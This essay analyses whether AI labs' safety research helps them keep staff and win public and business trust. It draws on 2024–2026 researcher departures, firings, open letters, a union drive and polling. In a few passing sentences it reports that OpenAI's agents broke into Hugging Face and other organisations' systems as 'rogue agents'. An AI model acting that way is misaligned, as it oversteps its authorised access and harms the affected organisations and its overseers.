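But safety research was also Leike's profession. Funding safety research attracts safety researchers, which is a reason to fund it only if the lab already wants that research done. Attracting talent is a separate reason only if the research also attracts people the lab wants for other work.

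Schulman comes closer to that. He had co-founded OpenAI and helped create ChatGPT, and his departure in August 2024 left the company with three of its 11 founders, according to Fortune (2024). He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research. He also wrote that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, so by his own account he wasn't leaving in protest. He left Anthropic in February 2025, after only about six months, and then joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

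Coxon is the best example of how the talent motive is supposed to work. He spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He chose Anthropic for its safety reputation, which therefore brought the company a capabilities researcher with experience at its main competitor. He resigned in September 2026.

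A researcher's destination alone can't show that they left because of safety. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein shapes, moved to Anthropic in June 2026 after nearly nine years at DeepMind. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* mentions Anthropic's fast-growing revenue from its coding product and raises the question of why neither money nor prestige kept DeepMind's leading scientists there. Counting Jumper as a safety-minded recruit would be a guess. The same month, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, left DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

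### Joining a lab despite doubts about it

Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent years writing about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's "model spec", the document that sets out how the model should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) goes through the objections to the move one at a time, so it is unusually good evidence of how a safety-minded applicant decides.

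Carlsmith puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He still thinks Anthropic will probably do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. In his view, Anthropic contributes to the race, but it can also do things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger or sharing evidence of it.

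He writes that he feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors, "specifically because I feel better about Anthropic's attitudes towards safety". This directly supports the talent motive. But he also says he could work at a company that did more harm than good overall, as long as his own work there did good. He knows people who care about safety and work at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. A lab could therefore attract someone who reasons this way by offering a useful safety job, even if the rest of its record was poor.

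Like the applicants in the LessWrong model, Carlsmith accepted his offer because of its consequences, but he also negotiated. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He says that he would have a strong reason to leave if he ended up writing much less than he wanted to. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for a similar freedom, but we can't tell whether Carlsmith did, because he doesn't discuss his salary or the jobs he might have taken instead.

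He also intends to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave or to see Anthropic's shares fall. That should help him keep his bargaining power, because a lab can more easily ignore an employee who can't afford to leave.

He worries that Anthropic already employs so many of the people who work on AI safety that they may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise it, and that some of them would do more good in governments or nonprofits. His only answer is that he thinks his particular job is better done at Anthropic, and he otherwise accepts that he is adding to the problem. Because he was already working on AI risk, his move also shows that a lab can gain a safety researcher without the world gaining one.

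Samin, a critic of Anthropic who posts on LessWrong, thinks labs attract safety researchers with what they say. He argues that OpenAI once hired a lot of talent because it was a nonprofit, and that Anthropic now does so by talking publicly about safety while lobbying against regulation. The claim about OpenAI has some support. Brundage, who later led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, wrote in 2019 that the company's nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. He left in October 2024, as OpenAI was preparing to become a more conventional company, and it broke up his team.

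Carlsmith had clearly looked beyond Anthropic's mission statement, as he discusses criticism of its changes to its scaling policy and of its secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Most applicants won't investigate a company so thoroughly. If a mission statement is enough to recruit them, the need for talent gives a lab a reason to publish one, but not to do much safety research.

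### Leaving the labs altogether

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's worst. He wants labs to disclose how quickly their models are improving, report near misses, and let outsiders check their safety measures. He doubts that the public will ever support limits on AI development unless labs do this, because it can't otherwise see what is happening.

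Benton's reasons for leaving don't include the size of Anthropic's safety team. More research at one lab wouldn't slow the others or show the public what goes on inside them, so Anthropic probably couldn't have kept him by funding more of it. He also doesn't mention the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped six months earlier.

A lab probably loses less when a safety researcher leaves for METR than for a competitor. METR doesn't sell a rival model, and the labs use its work. For example, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

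Coxon resigned publicly on September 7. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He asked other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

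His reasons show the limit of talent as a motive for labs to fund safety research. He joined the lab with the best reputation because he was concerned about safety, and when that lab also disappointed him, he had no better one to move to. Nolan reports that Anthropic hoped to go public as early as mid-October, so leaving then may also have cost him a lot of money.

Sharma's resignation is harder to interpret. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In his letter of February 9, 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't give a specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) includes him among safety staff who left that week over ethical concerns. That may be right, but his words could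 describe a dispute with Anthropic, unease about the whole industry, or a change in what he wanted from life.

People who leave the industry can still damage a lab's standing with officials. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees, wrote to the sponsor of the California safety bill SB 1047 that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Fortune reported. Former staff usually know more about a company than its other critics do, so a lab may lose some of the goodwill it hoped to gain from employing safety researchers if one of them becomes unhappy.

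### When the company makes the decision

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that its safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new role covering both research and safety. Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in under two years.

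The new structure could improve safety work, since people who work closely on a model's training can catch problems earlier. But one manager now has to weigh safety against progress as a launch approaches. If Heidecke left because of the change, OpenAI preferred the new structure to keeping him. If he had already decided to go, OpenAI may have used the vacancy to reorganise.

Safety teams can lose staff without anyone leaving the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led the team preparing for catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning. A count of departures would not include his move from safety to capabilities research. Because a company can reassign safety staff in this way, a safety team is an imperfect deposit in Klein and Leffler's sense.

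OpenAI's firing of Wang, Korbak and Balesni reveals more about what the company was willing to lose. The dismissals were public by October 2, 2026, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three published a letter about their dismissal on October 8. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

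The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company didn't give more specific reasons.

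Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to discuss safety problems with outsiders can easily break a company's confidentiality rules, particularly if the rules are vague. For the talent motive, the penalty OpenAI chose matters more than which account is right. The researchers fear that the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to speak freely. OpenAI could have foreseen that reaction, so it must have thought the breach serious enough to justify the dismissals anyway, or doubted that many people would leave.

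The Decoder reported that in 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety for a time, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive information. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left over the following months, though Leike's dispute about resources explains more of those departures than the firings do.

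Two cases from February 2026 involve objections to OpenAI's products. Hitzig resigned over the company's plans for advertising, which she feared could be used to manipulate people who confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed erotic content in the product. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The reason for her firing remains disputed, so her case is limited evidence about why safety staff leave. Hitzig's resignation shows that staff can object to how a lab makes money, which a larger safety team wouldn't necessarily resolve.

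Robinson's resignation became public within days of the three firings. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an *Atlantic* essay on October 3, he said that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wants labs to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes, and he doesn't think new laws alone would achieve this. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later, Robinson told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken".

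Robinson was the main author of the documents from which outsiders learn how carefully OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI kept publishing them while he was losing faith in how the company worked. Slower launches might have kept him there, but they would have cost OpenAI far more than another team of researchers would have.

### The people nobody hears about

Published cases can make leaving over safety look much more common than it is, because people who leave for that reason are the most likely to explain themselves publicly. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 20 of them over safety and 80 for other reasons. If half of those who left over safety explain themselves publicly, but only one in 40 of the others do, ten of the 12 public explanations will be about safety. That is more than 80% of the explanations, although safety caused only 20% of the departures.

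Other pressures keep safety complaints quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat, and Mowshowitz was still following the fallout that June in *OpenAI #8*. Few people would give up so much to speak freely, so some who left OpenAI over safety before it dropped the threat probably said nothing.

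There is even less public evidence about people who stay, though they matter most for judging whether safety research helps labs keep staff. An engineer who turns down a rival's offer because of the safety team has no reason to publish a letter about it, and neither does someone who never applied to a lab because of its record. We can therefore learn much more from published cases about labs that lost people over safety than about labs that kept them.

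Two people who stayed spoke up when Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees worry more. A lab can evidently keep people who agree with much of what its critics say.

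Benton says that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. Someone who believes this may stay whether the safety budget grows or shrinks, so a lab that credited its safety spending with keeping them would be overstating its effect.

### Whether departures changed safety spending

When a researcher resigns from a safety team, the lab immediately spends less on safety. About 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff left in 2024. At the $2 million per researcher assumed earlier, this would have saved the company $28 million a year, unless it replaced them. Some of the effort moved to Anthropic with Leike.

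Departures could still scare a lab's leaders into spending more on safety. The most plausible example is from August 2024, when Altman restated the 20% computing promise after months of resignations. But US senators had also written to him about safety the month before, and the new promise was too vague to show that spending rose.

OpenAI took much more expensive steps in the autumn of 2026. By early October it had cancelled a model because of problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models, and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. By then its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so it would have had ample reason to act even if nobody had resigned. As recently as August 28, around the time Benton left Anthropic, OpenAI had begun training a model far more powerful than any it had released.

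The clearest concession departing staff have won is more freedom to speak. After former employees publicised OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, the company said it would not take back their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. This required very little of OpenAI and gave nothing to the safety teams that some of these employees had left.

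## Letters, threats to quit and unions

A lab can usually cope with one resignation, but it may have to meet staff demands if hundreds of people threaten to leave together. AI staff have acted together several times since 2023, but they openly threatened to quit in only one of the five best-known cases.

| Action | Who took part | Main demand | Threat | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
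| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | More than 700 people, over 90% of staff | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Leave for Microsoft | Altman returned, and most of the directors who had fired him left |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | 13 people, mostly former staff | Freedom to report risks | None | Little that can be traced to the letter |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 people, about 1% of OpenAI's staff and less of Google's | Refuse some military uses of AI | None | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
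| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,324 people, including about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's | US government help in preparing to slow AI development | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Google DeepMind union drive, 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 UK staff would be covered | End military uses and let staff refuse projects | None yet | Ballot still to come |

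### The letter that brought Altman back

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

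Two of the three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The third, Sutskever, had changed his mind and signed the letter. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board the power to dismiss its chief executive partly so that it could restrain the company if profit and safety conflicted. The strongest show of staff power at any AI lab therefore weakened a body that was meant to protect safety. The staff weren't necessarily opposing safety, since the board never said that it had fired Altman over a safety dispute, and it explained so little that many signers may just have wanted to save the company.

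The threat was believable because the signers had little to lose by leaving. Microsoft would have hired the whole team, and staying at a company in turmoil could have ruined a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Staff who threatened to quit unless their lab delayed a model would be in a much weaker position, because the delay might lower the value of their shares and no rival is likely to offer jobs to all of them.

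A company that refuses a demand can expect to lose roughly

n × p × c

Here n is the number of people making the demand, p is the chance that each of them leaves if the company refuses, and c is the cost of each departure. With 700 signers, a 50% chance of leaving and the earlier figure of $2 million per departure, the expected loss is $700 million. OpenAI's real loss would have been far greater, since c rises steeply when half the staff leave in the same week. With 666 signers and a 2% chance of leaving, the expected loss is about $27 million, which the company can easily accept.

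### Letters without a threat

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, well under 1% of its staff, and all four withheld their names.

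Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the whistleblowers accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details, though the confidentiality agreements they were protesting may have been one reason. OpenAI had already dropped its threat to take back departing employees' shares. California's SB 53 later protected some lab employees who report serious dangers, but it is hard to say how much the whistleblowers' letter contributed.

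Former staff can't strike or threaten to quit, so they need help from someone with power over the company. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who wrote to California's attorney general to oppose OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company (Goldman 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The next month OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. The company had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, so their legal powers probably influenced the decision more than OpenAI's need for staff did.

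The military letter of February 2026 had many more signers. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures at first. Khan's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI by February 28. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the total eventually reached almost 1,000.

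The signers thought the Pentagon was pressuring each company by making it fear that the other would give in. They hoped that showing staff at both companies objected would make it easier for both to refuse. More than 100 Google AI employees also asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, The Decoder reported. Some employees of the two companies backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

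OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. In April more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work (ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*). Within days, Google had signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

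Google's staff had more success in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. The 2018 protest was larger, and some staff had shown they would leave. Google also risked less by giving in then, because in 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon could expect to be treated as Anthropic had been.

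Concern about jobs can attract more support than concern about how AI is used. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures from Google workers (ABC7 San Francisco (2026), *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*). That is about eight times as many as ICT Business counted on the April letter. More than 1,000 Amazon employees raised both concerns in a letter they signed anonymously, warning that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet (Paoli (2025), *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

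### A statement the employers supported

The largest of the safety statements, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace such research. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

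The list had 1,134 signatures when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the total at 1,324 by August 2. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes an early estimate that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The estimate uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, and the Google DeepMind figure may be too high because it divides signers from all of Google by DeepMind's staff alone.

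Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The staff and their employers were lobbying the government together, so the statement is poor evidence of what staff can get from an unwilling employer. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names. Within three months, two of the named signers, Coxon and the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori, had resigned, and OpenAI had fired a third, Wang.

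Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because the careful wording let them support preparing for a slowdown without saying that one was needed now or that AI might kill everyone. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the signers of playing down the danger. Both may be right, since a milder request attracts more signatures but applies less pressure.

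In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. The letter returned part of the task to the companies, whose staff had asked for government help because no lab could safely slow down alone. Members of Congress had also introduced bills that would let the government suspend dangerous models or require companies to be able to shut them down, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been enough reason to introduce those bills even without the staff's statement.

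### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff have sought a formal right to negotiate because they object to military work. The organisers wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. In a vote reported in early May 2026, 98% of participants backed seeking recognition for the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Only existing members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind could vote (Fortune, 2026), so the result doesn't measure support among staff as a whole.

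Later that month the Communication Workers Union announced talks with management (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). The talks failed, and on November 12 the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of *WIRED*'s reporting, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), recognition would cover about 1,000 people in product-focused roles. A union official accused management of treating the talks as box-ticking, while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

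At the start of December the ballot had still not taken place. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says that it would cover 1,200 staff and that a simple majority of votes would be enough. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Management argues that the law would let the union negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If management is right, staff could win the ballot and still have no formal say over military contracts, though a recognised union would find it easier to organise a strike. Liguori thinks DeepMind couldn't withstand a strike, but says that staff aren't close to holding one.

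Liguori resigned from Google on October 20. She had worked on using AI to save electricity, in a team that looked for socially useful applications, the kind of work a lab might expect to make its staff more loyal. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she came to call this work "building the nice face of the devil", because her colleagues talked about doing good but wouldn't discuss Google's contract with Israel. After resigning she spoke publicly, although her contract banned her for life from criticising Google.

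*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion of the ban and that some petitioned to remove it. By early November, Google had told its UK staff that it wouldn't enforce the ban against people who had left. It had also begun to drop the clause from new contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, and Steinhorn says it now plans to amend the old ones. Staff won these concessions within weeks, after months of pressure over military work had achieved nothing. OpenAI had made a similar concession in 2024. Letting former staff criticise the company causes a lab some embarrassment, but doesn't require it to give up a contract or delay a product.

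### Using a job offer to ask for more

People worried about AI risk sometimes advise candidates with an offer from a lab to ask for something before accepting, such as a larger alignment team or a published safety plan. They also advise candidates who decline to tell the recruiter why, and those who join to publicly praise whatever the lab does well. Recruiters have to explain to their managers why they lost a candidate, so a complaint that comes up often enough should reach the people who set budgets.

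It makes sense to negotiate before accepting an offer, because the lab has already decided that it wants the candidate, who often has another offer and doesn't yet own shares they might lose by leaving. But the evidence is a few anecdotes about candidates who won concessions. Carlsmith's case is better documented, but he negotiated the freedom to write only for himself.

A lab will rarely make a large change to win over one candidate. Suppose that losing a good candidate costs a lab $2 million and that a larger alignment team would cost $20 million a year. The lab will refuse to expand the team if only one person asks. But if 15 people a year turn the lab down because the team is too small, it loses $30 million, so expanding the team would save money. Amodei relies on this effect when he asks recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, although Anthropic benefits from the recruits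 whether or not its rivals respond.

The candidate's decision to join also has to depend on how the lab responds to the request. A lab has no reason to pay for a larger team if it can tell that the candidate will join anyway, which is the weakness of the applicants' position in the LessWrong model. The lab may also fail to keep its promise, as OpenAI's superalignment team found. Candidates are safer asking the lab to act before their first day, for example by publishing a policy, than accepting a promise about next year's budget.

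### How much power technical staff have

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that technical staff are so scarce that they have more power over AI than most people realise. An AI specialist had once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but outstanding researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year, and a lab couldn't quickly train replacements. The essay suggests that staff could demand a works council, an elected body that advises management, or a representative on the board.

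The scarcity argument is convincing for the few people a lab can't replace, but a much broader group signs open letters. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" included a recruiter and an account executive. DeepMind's organisers also doubt that scarcity will last. They told Steinhorn they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI can replace researchers too.

The essay is less convincing when it suggests that staff may care more about AI's risks than their bosses do. It counts Altman's return as an example of staff power but doesn't mention that it removed directors concerned about safety. At Anthropic, Marks has said that more senior employees worry more, and Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" while about nine in ten of his employees did not. Some of them may have agreed with it and not bothered to sign, but the numbers give little reason to think staff are pushing a reluctant leadership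 towards safety.

Staff did not ask their employer to spend more on safety research in any of the five cases. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that alignment needed more resources than people had thought, but the only request in the statement itself was for government action. Labs may already fund enough research to keep most of their safety-minded staff content, in which case the talent motive is working without letters. Or staff may share Benton's view that competition between labs is the bigger problem.

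OpenAI's superalignment team made requests for the chips the company had promised, which was the closest thing to a demand for research funding. More than 700 OpenAI employees had threatened to quit unless Altman returned, but there is no public sign that they threatened to quit over the chips.

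## What safety work does for public trust and sales

Customers, unlike staff, can't see how a lab treats its safety team. They might trust a lab because its models work reliably, because its leaders took a public stand on principle, or because it publishes good safety research. Trust based on published research would give a lab a reason to pay for research that never improves its product, but nearly all the evidence is about the other two reasons.

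### Trust in AI companies

The polling company Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026, just after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In the table, "trust" counts anyone who answered "a lot" or "some".

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion | Change in trust minus distrust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
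|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% | +6.0 points |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% | +1.4 points |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% | −2.2 points |

Anthropic does better than OpenAI among people who have an opinion, but nearly three quarters of Americans have no opinion. Gemini gained far more trust over the year than Anthropic did, although Anthropic built its reputation on safety.

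On May 6, Morning Consult also asked 1,048 American adults which of a list of statements about AI companies they agreed with. Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products could do, while 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. The 13% is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because even the most popular positive statement, that AI companies make information easier to find, got only 31%. Still, years of published safety research have not persuaded many people that the companies are sincere about limiting harm.

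Distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. The share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after trust in the main AI brands began to fall in October 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar decline in trust. The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%. That question covers any business that uses AI, such as a shop or an insurer, so it is weak evidence about trust in the labs.

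Anthropic looks much stronger in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the companies most on Americans' minds. It came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic almost equally, whereas OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans. People rated only companies they said they knew (Axios, 2026, on the poll's methods), so Anthropic's score comes from the minority who had heard of it. Harris collected the ratings between February 13 and March 3, when the Pentagon dispute was at its height, so the ranking may reflect that dispute more than anything Anthropic's researchers had done.

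### What business buyers ask for

Large companies have more reason than consumers to investigate a supplier. The venture capital firm a16z (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy in their choice of model, according to SaaStr's *a16z enterprise AI spending is growing 75 a year*.

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, repeated the survey with 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. More than a third preferred proprietary models to open ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that their reasons were faster improvement, a shortage of in-house AI skills and data security. Their trust in labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had grown considerably over two years, while the public's was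 falling. But a16z, which ran the survey, invests in AI companies, and these answers explain why buyers chose proprietary models, not why they chose one lab over another.

The research firm Futurum asked what companies look for in an AI supplier. Technical expertise came first, followed by data handling and privacy controls (51%) and price (45%). In *AI Vendor Race*, a report from the consultancy Gartner, Adrian Lee (2026) advises technology companies to build better guardrails because they remove buyers' objections and so speed up sales. The report also found that chief executives of technology companies rank AI security and risk last among their urgent priorities.

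Buyers in these surveys want a supplier that protects their data and delivers a working product. A lab can satisfy them with good engineering, and some safety research contributes to that. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developers' experiments may matter a great deal to everyone else, but it probably doesn't help a bank's purchasing department.

### The Pentagon dispute and the app charts

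Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract in late February 2026 because it refused to loosen its limits on military use. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on February 28. Consumers responded within hours, according to Kara Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), which uses estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower.

Americans uninstalled ChatGPT that Saturday at nearly four times the previous day's rate. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days, and in-app subscription revenue rose 60%. Claude reached the top of the US App Store on Saturday. On Monday, March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

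These percentages exaggerate how much the market changed, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday but were only 2% lower than in the previous week, so much of the drop was probably due to the weekend.

Claude had also been rising in the App Store before the dispute peaked, climbing about 100 places from 124th between January 28 and February 22. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) credits new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Similarweb also cautioned against crediting the dispute alone. Even Gemini's downloads grew faster than usual that weekend, though some of those users may have been leaving ChatGPT.

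The refusal probably caused most of the jump on those few days, since nothing else explains why ChatGPT uninstalls rose so sharply on the day of OpenAI's deal. The refusal's long-term effect is harder to judge, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called it unclear at the time.

Payment records suggest that the gain in customers lasted. Indagari, a company that analyses card transactions, tracked about 28 million American consumers and found that the number paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. According to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), the growth continued after a spike in sign-ups in March. ChatGPT remained far ahead and was better at keeping new users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* notes that the card data leaves out business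 customers, who provide much of Anthropic's revenue.

Relatively few new customers could make up for the lost contract. Most new subscribers chose the plan that costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. At that price, about 830,000 subscribers, or roughly one American adult in 300, would bring in $200 million a year. A company can therefore profit from a stand that most of the country never hears about, if a small group cares enough to switch. The revenue estimate leaves out any business customers the dispute frightened away.

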